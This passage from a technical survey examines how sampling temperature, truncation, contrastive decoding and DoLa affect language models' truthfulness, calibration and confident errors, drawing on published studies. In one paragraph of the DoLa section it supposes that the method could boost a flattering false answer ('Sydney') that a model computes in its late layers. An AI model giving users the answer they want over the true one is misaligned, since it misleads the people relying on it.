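How easily a model collapses depends partly on its training, so the weights and the decoder interact. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which has the same base model but different later training, lost 19. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, because La Rosa used only 50 questions per test and the main MMLU-Pro set was all business questions. On a second set drawn from every subject, Llama 3.1 8B again lost far more than two of the stable models.

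Truncation greatly improved the accuracy of the collapsing models but did little for the others. At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation method improved the fragile models that La Rosa tried it on, and the best method for each model and test brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For six of the stable models, the largest gain over plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 was 3.3 points. Truncation can do little more for truthfulness because it removes improbable tokens, and popular misconceptions are not improbable.

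### How the choice of questions decides the result

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) seems to show a much stronger effect on factual accuracy, but it tested each model only on questions that model had already answered correctly. In the three-answer example, this mostly keeps the questions where A is true and discards those where B is true, so accuracy had plenty of room to fall and almost none to rise. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose in every model, and small Llama models lost over 60% of it in some cases.

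TruthfulQA, one of the best-known tests of truthfulness, selects questions in the opposite direction. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They drew several answers from the largest GPT-3 model at temperatures above zero and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. With this experience, they wrote 380 more, which they did not filter, for a total of 817.

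TruthfulQA's main results used greedy decoding. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. An appendix repeats the GPT-3 tests at a temperature of 1, taking either a single sample or the most probable of 20, and larger models still did worse. So the trend with size did not depend on greedy decoding, although each model's score could still have changed with the decoding method.

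On questions chosen this way, a model's favourite answer is often the misconception, which is where greedy decoding should do badly. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, found exactly that with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The harder top-p truncated the distribution, the closer its accuracy came to that of greedy decoding:

| Decoder | TruthfulQA accuracy, GPT-2 XL |
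|---|---|
| Greedy | 33.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.57 | 35.5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.75 | 37.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.86 | 38.9% |
| Sampling without truncation | 42.1% |

Top-k sampling with k = 64 did best of all, at 43.6%.

Some of this gain may not reflect knowledge. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a falsehood, so "I have no comment" and irrelevant replies both pass. One very small model in their tests was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 8%. Random sampling could similarly steer a weak model away from a misconception without producing the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues report a single accuracy figure, which does not distinguish avoiding the misconception from stating the fact.

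Sampling did not reliably beat greedy decoding on other tasks. With Llama 2 7B on MBPP, a test of short programming problems, greedy decoding scored 24.0% and no sampling method exceeded 22.1%. On HumanEval, another programming test, greedy decoding had the lowest score, at 2.4%, and the best sampling method reached 6.9%.

### Why the advice conflicts

Consistent with these results, suppliers recommend very different temperatures. La Rosa lists 0.15 for Mistral's instruct models, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 in llama.cpp (a popular program for running open models) and 1 in the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. The best setting depends on the task, the model and which errors people count.

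In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of facts. They asked for lists of 25 items on topics with at most 15 correct ones, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. With greedy decoding, Pythia-12B, an open research model, often repeated items it had already listed. At higher temperatures it repeated less, invented more, and produced fewer correct items. Top-p sampling gave the same pattern. Sampling loses some correct items because it doesn't always pick the most likely token. If the first token of a correct item has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling misses it about half the time.

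An evaluator who counts invented facts would therefore choose a low temperature for this task, and one who counts repetition would choose a higher one. Readers can spot a repeated item at a glance but may have to look up an invented one to catch it, so a higher temperature can make the text look better while making it less truthful.

Repetition is still a problem in newer models, especially with long documents. In Roig's tests with 128,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B ran on to the length limit in 14.1% of responses at a temperature of 0 and 2.1% at a temperature of 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.59% and 0.05%. Greedy decoding can't leave a loop as long as the next repeated token is the most probable one, but sampling eventually picks a different token.

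### How one early token commits the rest

In the three-answer example, an answer is a single choice, but most answers involve choosing many tokens. Suppose a user asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model opens with "No" 80% of the time and "Yes" 20% of the time. After "Yes", 95% of the time it goes on to say that Sydney is the capital, because text that starts by agreeing usually continues to agree. One unlikely draw can therefore produce a false answer in which every later token is highly probable. Lowering the temperature after the first token would make a correction even less likely.

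La Rosa cites work by Troshin and colleagues that traces drops in math performance at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. Ivgi and colleagues note that once a model has settled into a fallback, such as inventing a fact, later tokens may have high logits even though the model was uncertain at first. This makes such errors hard to detect from the later probabilities.

Greedy decoding can also commit to a bad opening. Suppose instead that the model opens with "Yes" 40% of the time and with "No", "Actually" and "Canberra" 20% of the time each, and that only "Yes" leads to a false answer. The answer is true 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 43% of the time at 0.5, and never with greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature makes the false answer more likely than the true one without changing the ranking of the four opening tokens, because the true answer's probability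 is split among three openings and temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole answers.

A model that reasons before answering has a chance to correct a bad start, which may be one reason Pan and colleagues' models were so stable. But in a small check on 25 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points at the higher temperature even with its reasoning mode on.

Such errors depend on the weights as well as the decoder. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) likewise list decoding as one cause of hallucination, but note that it can compound the effects of biased or incomplete training data.

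Factual-nucleus sampling makes top-p stricter as a sentence proceeds, to reduce the errors that random sampling introduces. The idea is that a sentence can begin in many ways without being false, while its later words have to fit the facts. The threshold might start at 0.9, shrink by 10% with each token until it reaches a floor of 0.3, and return to 0.9 at the next sentence. By the twelfth token, the decoder would be choosing from a very short list, often a single token. This protects a name or date near the end of a sentence from an unlucky draw, but it gives much less protection against a wrong "Yes" at the start, where the threshold is loosest.

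## Is calibration set by training or by sampling?

Calibration comes mostly from training. Base models tend to have confidence that matches their accuracy, and the training that turns them into assistants often makes them overconfident. Adjusting confidence up or down during decoding can correct part of the problem, but it does little to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Calibration matters for honesty because every model gets some things wrong, and a false answer misleads people much less if it comes with an appropriate warning.

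### Measuring overconfidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum_m (n_m/N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions (the figures are invented).

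| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A low ECE does not make confidence informative. This model got 69 answers right, so if it had reported 69% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have shown which answers to check. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.58. Always reporting 69% would give 0.5, which is no better than chance.

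### What temperature scaling can correct

Temperature scaling is the simplest fix for overconfidence. The operator picks the temperature T that makes confidence match accuracy on questions with known answers. With two options, the first group's 90% confidence corresponds to a gap of ln 9 between the logits. A temperature of 2 halves this gap to ln 3, which gives 75% confidence and matches the group's accuracy. It also lowers the second group's confidence from 60% to 55%, which is too low. The ECE still falls from 0.09 to 0.02.

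On a single choice, adjusting the temperature can correct how confident the model is, but it doesn't change the order of the options, so the model makes the same 31 mistakes. The first group also still ranks above the second, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

Rescaling the reported confidence also differs from sampling at the new temperature. If the model sampled its answers at T = 2, it would pick its most likely answer in the first group only 75% of the time, and accuracy there would drop from 75% to 62.5%. An operator who wants calibrated confidence and good answers can decode greedily and apply the temperature only to the confidence score.

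The repair adds only one number's worth of outside information for all questions, because someone had to look up the right answers to choose T. A developer could also build that number into the output matrix, as with the temperature edit described earlier, so this kind of calibration can be put in either the decoder or the weights.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The examples so far use token probability, which comes from the weights once the decoder has selected an answer. A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I'm 90% sure", or an operator can sample several answers and count how many agree in meaning.

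Agreement among samples depends on the sampling temperature. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, about 70% of samples say Canberra at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, while greedy decoding always produces perfect agreement. Stated confidence also depends on the decoder, because the decoder picks the "90" in "90% sure" like any other token.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each answer implied that the model knew the date, but the disagreement between them showed that it was guessing.

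None of these measures is clearly best. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that instruct models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities, but also evidence that stated confidence is too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people talk about uncertainty. Instruct models are also significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

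### Why base models start out calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer). They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including ones with under a billion parameters.

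Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the pretraining objective, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If a model puts 70% on its top answers but they are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by shifting some probability away from them, and training should find such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. They acknowledge gaps in the argument, since they prove one step fully and only weaker versions of the others.

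The theory correctly predicts an exception for step-by-step reasoning, because a model usually can't determine what answer it will reach before it reasons. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it led by only a small margin because many individual attempts were wrong.

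Pretraining fits a base model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, so sampling at a different temperature can spoil its calibration. Sampling at 0.5, for example, would turn a well-calibrated 70% into an overconfident 88%. The operator can restore the calibration by setting the temperature back to 1.

Later training can do more lasting damage to calibration. The best-known early example is GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, according to plots OpenAI published in 2023 (reprinted by Kalai and colleagues). Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in many newer instruct models. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on example answers did little harm, but direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, left Mistral-7B significantly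 miscalibrated.

### Calibrated models still make things up

A calibrated model can still produce false statements, and under some conditions it must. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it accurately represents its ignorance by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, but a decoder that samples one of those dates will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors, which extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, it is roughly

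error rate ≥ singleton rate − δ

A base model's error rate on facts like birthdays should be at least about the singleton rate minus δ, where the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once and δ measures miscalibration. The full bound subtracts two more terms, which become small with enough training data and enough possible wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

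The bound applies to base models and does not make hallucination inevitable. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ. With a calibrated model, a decoder could similarly refuse to answer whenever the most likely date has a low probability. That would remove most invented birthdays, as long as a low probability still indicates that the model hasn't learned the date.

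### How post-training multiplies confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that this signal was much weaker in the instruct models they tested than in their base versions. They tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers many obscure people and things. All the models used greedy decoding. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if it scored at least 0.95.

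| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruct | Increase | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share of confident answers wrong, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
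| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, give a fairer picture than the headline 10- to 35-fold increase in confident errors. Some increase was to be expected, because the instruct models gave two to four times as many confident answers overall, including correct ones. But when a calibrated model is at least 95% confident, it should be wrong at most 5% of the time. All five base models met that standard, and none of the instruct models did. ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 for the base models and from 0.262 to 0.400 for the instruct models.

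The geometric mean is a generous measure of confidence. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 1 has a 50% chance of appearing but scores 0.79. This makes comparisons between models unreliable if one writes longer answers than the other. Huang and colleagues partly address the problem with Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Its answers stayed at about three tokens at every stage. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after fine-tuning on examples, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Over the same stages, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%.

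Their explanation is that DPO never stops rewarding a larger gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Even if the model has no information about either, training can widen the gap by raising the logits of whichever answer happened to be preferred in the data.

### Is the chat format to blame?

Instruct models normally receive a question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Huang and colleagues removed the template from three of the models to test whether the confident errors would disappear.

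| Model | Base | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, no chat format | Increase without chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times |

They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The table only partly supports this. Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the instruct models' bare prompt lacked.

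The chat template's share of the difference between base and instruct models matters less for deciding between training and sampling. The template is part of the context, and it has this effect only because training taught the model to respond to it. Decoding was greedy throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

The counts deserve some caution because they are inconsistent across tables. Mistral-7B's instruct model has 1,366 confident errors in the main comparison and 1,630 in the formatting test, while Qwen3-8B has 1,768 and 924. The figure of 35.4 times is listed for Qwen3-8B in the first table and for Llama 3 8B in the second. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after post-training in the main results but rises by 9 to 15 points in a breakdown by question set. Confident errors increase several-fold in every version, so the direction seems reliable, but the exact multiples do not. The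 models are also far smaller than today's leading ones, which may behave differently.

### What sampling again can and can't reveal

If overconfidence came from greedy decoding, sampling several answers should expose it. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each of a set of confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's persisted, meaning the model repeated the same false answer. At a temperature of 1, persistence fell to 44.1% and 49.5%, but the right answer still appeared in only 12.4% and 10.8% of cases. The extra randomness mostly replaced one false answer with others.

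Much of this is unavoidable given how they chose the errors. At a temperature of 1, a three-token answer with a score of 0.95 has an 86% chance of being drawn in any one sample, so when the weights put that much probability on a falsehood, ordinary sampling will usually return it.

Semantic entropy is a more refined way to look for disagreement. It groups sampled answers by meaning and computes

entropy = −sum_k p_k ln p_k

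where p_k is the share of samples in group k. Ten answers that all name Sydney have an entropy of 0, and an even split between Sydney and Canberra has an entropy of 0.69. A high value should warn that the model is guessing, as it would for the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3. In Huang and colleagues' base models, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. In the instruct models this dropped to 0.51, which is practically useless.

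The instruct models' probabilities still carried some information about which answers were right. Among answers with confidence of at least 0.95, agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, while the exact confidence score reached 0.661 and 0.723. Ten samples can rarely distinguish a 96% chance from a 99% chance, but the probabilities show the difference directly. The activations carried even more information. A simple classifier trained on labelled middle-layer activations from a heavily DPO-trained Mistral-7B separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79.

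### Remedies at run time

Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies that don't change the weights: a prompt that encourages caution, a second turn in which the model reviews its answer, a vote among sampled answers, DoLa (which contrasts the model's later and earlier layers), and a cut-off that withholds answers when the entropy of the token probabilities is too high. None removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of confident correct answers.

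The 97% condition has a large influence on that result. When the remedies were free to break it, some removed far more errors:

| Remedy | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa, Llama 3 8B | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Vote among ten samples, Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Tuned entropy cut-off, Mistral-7B | 8.3% | 97.7% |
| Strict entropy cut-off, Mistral-7B | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| Strict entropy cut-off, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 67.1% |
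| Cautious prompt, Qwen3-8B | 74.8% | 65.2% |

The small gains at the top are even less impressive than they look, because rerunning greedy decoding alone removed 3.7% of Mistral-7B's confident errors. The larger gains are real, but they come with a large loss of right answers. Qwen3-8B has about three confident right answers for each confident error in the main results, so at these rates the cautious prompt would lose about 1,790 right answers to prevent about 1,320 false ones, a trade that a hospital might accept but a quiz app would not.

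### When the decoder changes which errors stand out

*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) gives the decoder a larger role. The experiment kept each model's weights fixed, changed the decoder, and measured how well uncertainty scores flagged bad outputs in trivia, summarisation, translation and programming.

Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. They discard the most uncertain outputs first and plot the average quality of those that remain. They then compare the area under this curve with the area they would get by discarding the worst outputs first. On their scale, 100 means that uncertainty identifies bad outputs perfectly, and a negative figure means that better outputs tend to have higher uncertainty. The table gives averages over seven combinations of task and quality score, with uncertainty based on the probability of the whole output.

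| Decoder | Llama 3 8B after RLHF | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 30.5 |
| Contrastive search | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Beam search | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| DoLa | 19.7 | 30.8 |
| Contrastive decoding | −19.1 | not reported |

(RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contrastive search, despite its name, is not a form of contrastive decoding. It avoids tokens whose internal representations are too similar to those of earlier tokens, which reduces repetition.)

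Hashimoto and colleagues recommend contrastive search, but it beats greedy decoding by at most a point here, and they report the best of three settings for it on each task, whereas greedy decoding has no setting to tune. More importantly, some decoders do much worse. Contrastive decoding turned a moderately useful warning signal into a misleading one without any change to the main model's weights. This is probably because it replaces the model's probabilities with altered scores, which no longer reflect the probability the model assigned to an answer. An operator could avoid this by choosing tokens with the altered scores and reading confidence from the original probabilities.

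Ordinary random sampling made almost no difference. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B Chat, the average was 31.2 for greedy decoding, 30.8 for temperature sampling and 31.0 for top-p sampling.

The best decoder also depended on training. Beam search gave better warnings in more cases when Llama 3 8B had only been fine-tuned on examples than after RLHF, which tends to make token probabilities more extreme. RLHF made the warnings worse on trivia, lowering the ratio, but tended to improve them on German-to-English translation. DPO brought fewer improvements.

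This fits with the steep rise in overconfidence that Huang and colleagues found, because the prediction-rejection ratio depends only on how outputs are ranked. If post-training doubled every logit gap on two-option questions, ECE could get much worse while the ranking stayed the same. The trivia result is also hard to interpret. Quality there meant word overlap with a short reference answer, and under greedy decoding the average fell from 53.0 before RLHF to 5.8 after. The drop probably reflects longer, chattier answers more than lost knowledge, so uncertainty may have predicted answer length as much as correctness.

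### Training calibration back in

If training damages calibration, more training should be able to repair it, and there is some evidence that it can. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3 models already trained with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them on their own correct answers. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was then 0.034, compared with 0.135 for models given further reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning also improved calibration slightly, but only because the models became more accurate while staying just as confident. *CALIBER* (2026) instead rewards a model for stating well-calibrated confidence both before and after it reasons, and reports a good balance between the two in a 7-billion-parameter model.

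Huang and colleagues changed DPO itself by capping the gap it can reward, with a lower cap where the original model was unsure. After one pass through the training data, Mistral-7B made only 2.4% fewer confident errors with the cap than without it. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the cap and 2,409 without it. The cap slowed the loss of calibration but did not prevent it, as ECE still rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

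Developers also have an incentive to train models to be more confident. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points to the expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Training a model to do well on these benchmarks will teach it to guess.

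They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and with 0.9 it costs nine. Testers could check whether a model answers and abstains at the right times across several targets, without asking it for a number at all.

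Under this rule, the cautious prompt raises Qwen3-8B's score only if the penalty for a mistake is large enough. Under ordinary grading the prompt lowers the score, because it reduces the number of right answers and earns no credit for avoiding wrong ones. Based on the counts in the main results, the penalty must exceed about 1.35 points, which corresponds to a target of roughly 0.57. Based on the conflicting counts in the breakdown by question set, the penalty must exceed 5 points.

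## Does contrastive decoding make answers more truthful?

Better calibration doesn't change which answer a model ranks highest, even when that answer is false. Contrastive decoding is meant to change the top answer without retraining the model. It made the open models of 2023 noticeably more truthful, although scoring choices exaggerated some of the gains. The same methods have helped newer chat models much less, and in several tests they made answers worse.

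### Subtracting a weaker model

The method began as a way to write better prose. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted long passages that neither repeated themselves nor drifted off the topic. They ran a large model, the expert, alongside a small one from the same family, the amateur, and scored each possible next token by

score = log p_expert − log p_amateur

Small models repeat themselves and drift even more than large ones do, so the subtraction lowers the scores of tokens that both models favour because of these faults. It can also raise the scores of facts that only the large model has learned. In one example, the large model tends to repeat "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. Contrastive decoding ranks "1961" first.

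Used alone, this score badly misranks both very unlikely and very likely tokens. In the same example, the expert gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the amateur's is tens of thousands of times smaller, so "NetMessage" scores higher than any sensible word. After "unic", both models give the ending that makes "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so it scores almost zero and worse endings score higher.

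The plausibility constraint deals with both problems. Before scoring, the decoder discards every token whose probability under the expert is less than a fraction α of the top token's probability. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. If the top token has more than 10/11 of the probability, about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the decoder has to take the top one. The contrast therefore affects the choice of token only when the expert is unsure. The constraint is also a form of truncation, which matters for interpreting later results.

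Human judges preferred text from contrastive decoding to text from top-p sampling for coherence, by 2.6 to 1. The tests covered fluency, coherence and variety but not factual accuracy.

Like proxy-tuning, contrastive decoding uses a second set of weights, but the operator chooses this second model, the amateur, because it is weak, and it adds few facts of its own. Its probabilities are a rough guide to which of the expert's probabilities to discount. If the amateur gave every token the same probability, it would have no effect, and the method would reduce to searching for the expert's most probable text.

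### How DoLa contrasts a model with itself

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, removed the need for a second model and aimed the method at facts. A network computes in a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector for the current token before the output matrix turns it into logits. LLaMA-7B, from the first generation of Meta's open models, has 32 layers. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) uses an unfinished stage of this calculation as the amateur. For each token, it takes four steps:

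1. Apply the output matrix to the vectors from a set of early layers, as if the network had stopped there. Each of these layers then has its own next-token distribution, just as the last layer does.
2. Pick the early layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.
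3. Discard every token whose last-layer probability is below α times the highest one, again with α = 0.1.
4. Score the remaining tokens by log(q_last/q_early) and apply softmax to get new probabilities.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Washington State?" and the constraint removes every token except the two below, because all the others have a last-layer probability under 0.05.

| Token | Last layer | Early layer | Ratio | Probability after contrast |
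|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Olympia | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.8 |

Softmax undoes the logarithm, so the new probabilities are the ratios divided by their sum. Greedy decoding from the last layer would output "Seattle", and changing the temperature would not make Olympia more likely than Seattle. DoLa picks Olympia because its probability grew between the two layers and Seattle's did not.

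Chuang and colleagues chose this rule after examining how LLaMA-7B's predictions change from layer to layer. When the next token was part of a name or a date, the distribution kept changing up to the last few layers, but for words like "was" and "the", it had usually settled by the middle layers. They concluded that the upper layers add factual knowledge, which the contrast should amplify.

But the rule favors any answer whose probability rises in the later layers, whether or not it is true. Suppose the user hopes to hear that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An early layer gives Canberra a probability of 0.5 and Sydney 0.1, and the later layers shift toward the answer the user wants, ending at 0.4 and 0.5. The ratios of final to early probability are 0.8 and 5, so DoLa raises Sydney from 50% to 86%. The method would therefore increase dishonesty in a model that computes the true answer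 early and the flattering one late. The experiments on DoLa and its successors described below measure factual accuracy and reasoning without pressuring the model to lie, so they can't show how often this happens.

DoLa uses no outside facts, but it isn't quite an ordinary decoder, because it reads the model's activations. Huang and colleagues found that these can contain information that the final probabilities lack. The constraint limits how much DoLa can do with that information. At the usual α, DoLa can't replace any token with a probability above 91%, which probably helps explain why it removed so few of the confident errors in their tests.

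### The 2023 results

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA on the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, using greedy decoding throughout. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The prompt allowed the reply "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative. For the larger models, they also tried the expert-amateur method, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur.

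| Model and decoder | True | Declined to answer | True among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, greedy | 30.4% | 2.9% | 28% |
| LLaMA-7B, DoLa | 42.1% | 0.6% | 42% |
| LLaMA-33B, greedy | 62.5% | 38.1% | 39% |
| LLaMA-33B, expert-amateur | 81.5% | 62.7% | 50% |
| LLaMA-33B, DoLa | 56.4% | 8.2% | 53% |
| LLaMA-65B, greedy | 50.2% | 19.1% | 38% |
| LLaMA-65B, expert-amateur | 75.0% | 44.6% | 55% |
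| LLaMA-65B, DoLa | 54.3% | 4.8% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every refusal counted as true. By this measure, DoLa added 13 or 14 points at every size, which is a substantial improvement for a decoder. The improvement isn't visible in the raw figures for LLaMA-33B, whose truthful share fell by 6 points because it answered questions it had declined under greedy decoding. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment under greedy decoding, but under DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

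Most of the expert-amateur method's 81.5% comes from refusals. LLaMA-33B declined 62.7% of the questions and gave a true answer to only about 19%, compared with 24% under greedy decoding. The contrast amplifies whatever the expert does more than the amateur. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the 33B model follows instructions better than the 7B amateur, so the subtraction amplified its tendency to say "I have no comment", a reply the prompt mentions, more than it amplified its knowledge.

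The expert-amateur method looks better on the summary score, the share of answers that are both true and informative. On LLaMA-33B it scores 36.7%, against 31.7% for greedy decoding and 49.1% for DoLa. But 36.7% is exactly the product of the method's truthful and informative percentages, and the other two scores are not calculated that way, so the three are probably not directly comparable. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa scored 40.8%, close to the 43.5% for inference-time intervention, a steering method that learns from labelled answers.

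TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made answers. One score, MC2, is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers. DoLa raised it from 40.6 to 63.8 on LLaMA-7B, but on this test alone, Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax because the results were better without it. With the softmax, MC2 reached 52.2, so half of the rise came from leaving it out. A simpler score, MC1, counts how often the best true answer ranks first. It rose from 25.6 to 32.2 without the softmax and to 31.9 with it, a smaller gain that barely depends on the softmax.

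DoLa improved reasoning modestly, adding 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of inference, and about 2 points on school mathematics for every model size except the smallest. The expert-amateur method lowered LLaMA-33B's mathematics score from 33.8% to 28.4%.

### Do the gains come from late knowledge?

If DoLa works by finding the layer where facts enter, its choice of layer should vary from token to token. But Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found that on LLaMA-7B it picked layer 16 in over 80% of TruthfulQA cases. That was the lowest layer available, since Chuang and colleagues let DoLa choose only from the upper half of the model's layers for this test.

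The choice of which layer to contrast with the last may not matter much for TruthfulQA. When Chuang and colleagues always contrasted the last layer of LLaMA-7B with layer 0, the MC1 score was 31.6, almost the same as with the full method. Layer 0 is the stored vector for the latest token, before the network has combined it with the rest of the text. Everything the model computes about the question comes after layer 0, so this contrast can't isolate facts that emerge in late layers.

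Choosing the layer at random is a more useful test, because it keeps DoLa's arithmetic but removes its basis for picking a particular layer. Chuang and colleagues tried this on FACTOR, where the model has to pick the factual continuation of a passage from four options. With LLaMA-13B on Wikipedia passages, accuracy was 62.6% with ordinary scoring, 66.2% with DoLa and 54.8% with random layers. With LLaMA-7B, random layers raised accuracy by 1 point and DoLa by nearly 4. Some layers clearly make better contrasts than others, though the reason may not be the one behind DoLa's design.

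DoLa's effect also depends on model size. It cut the accuracy of a 335-million-parameter GPT-2 model on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%, which is below chance. Chuang and colleagues suggest that such a small model hasn't learned enough facts for its layers to differ in a useful way.

### What happened on newer models

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found a different problem in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the early-layer distributions that DoLa uses were almost even across the vocabulary. On 1,000 trivia prompts, their entropy averaged 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the last layer and 11.76 for a completely even spread over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens appeared in the last layer's top 25.

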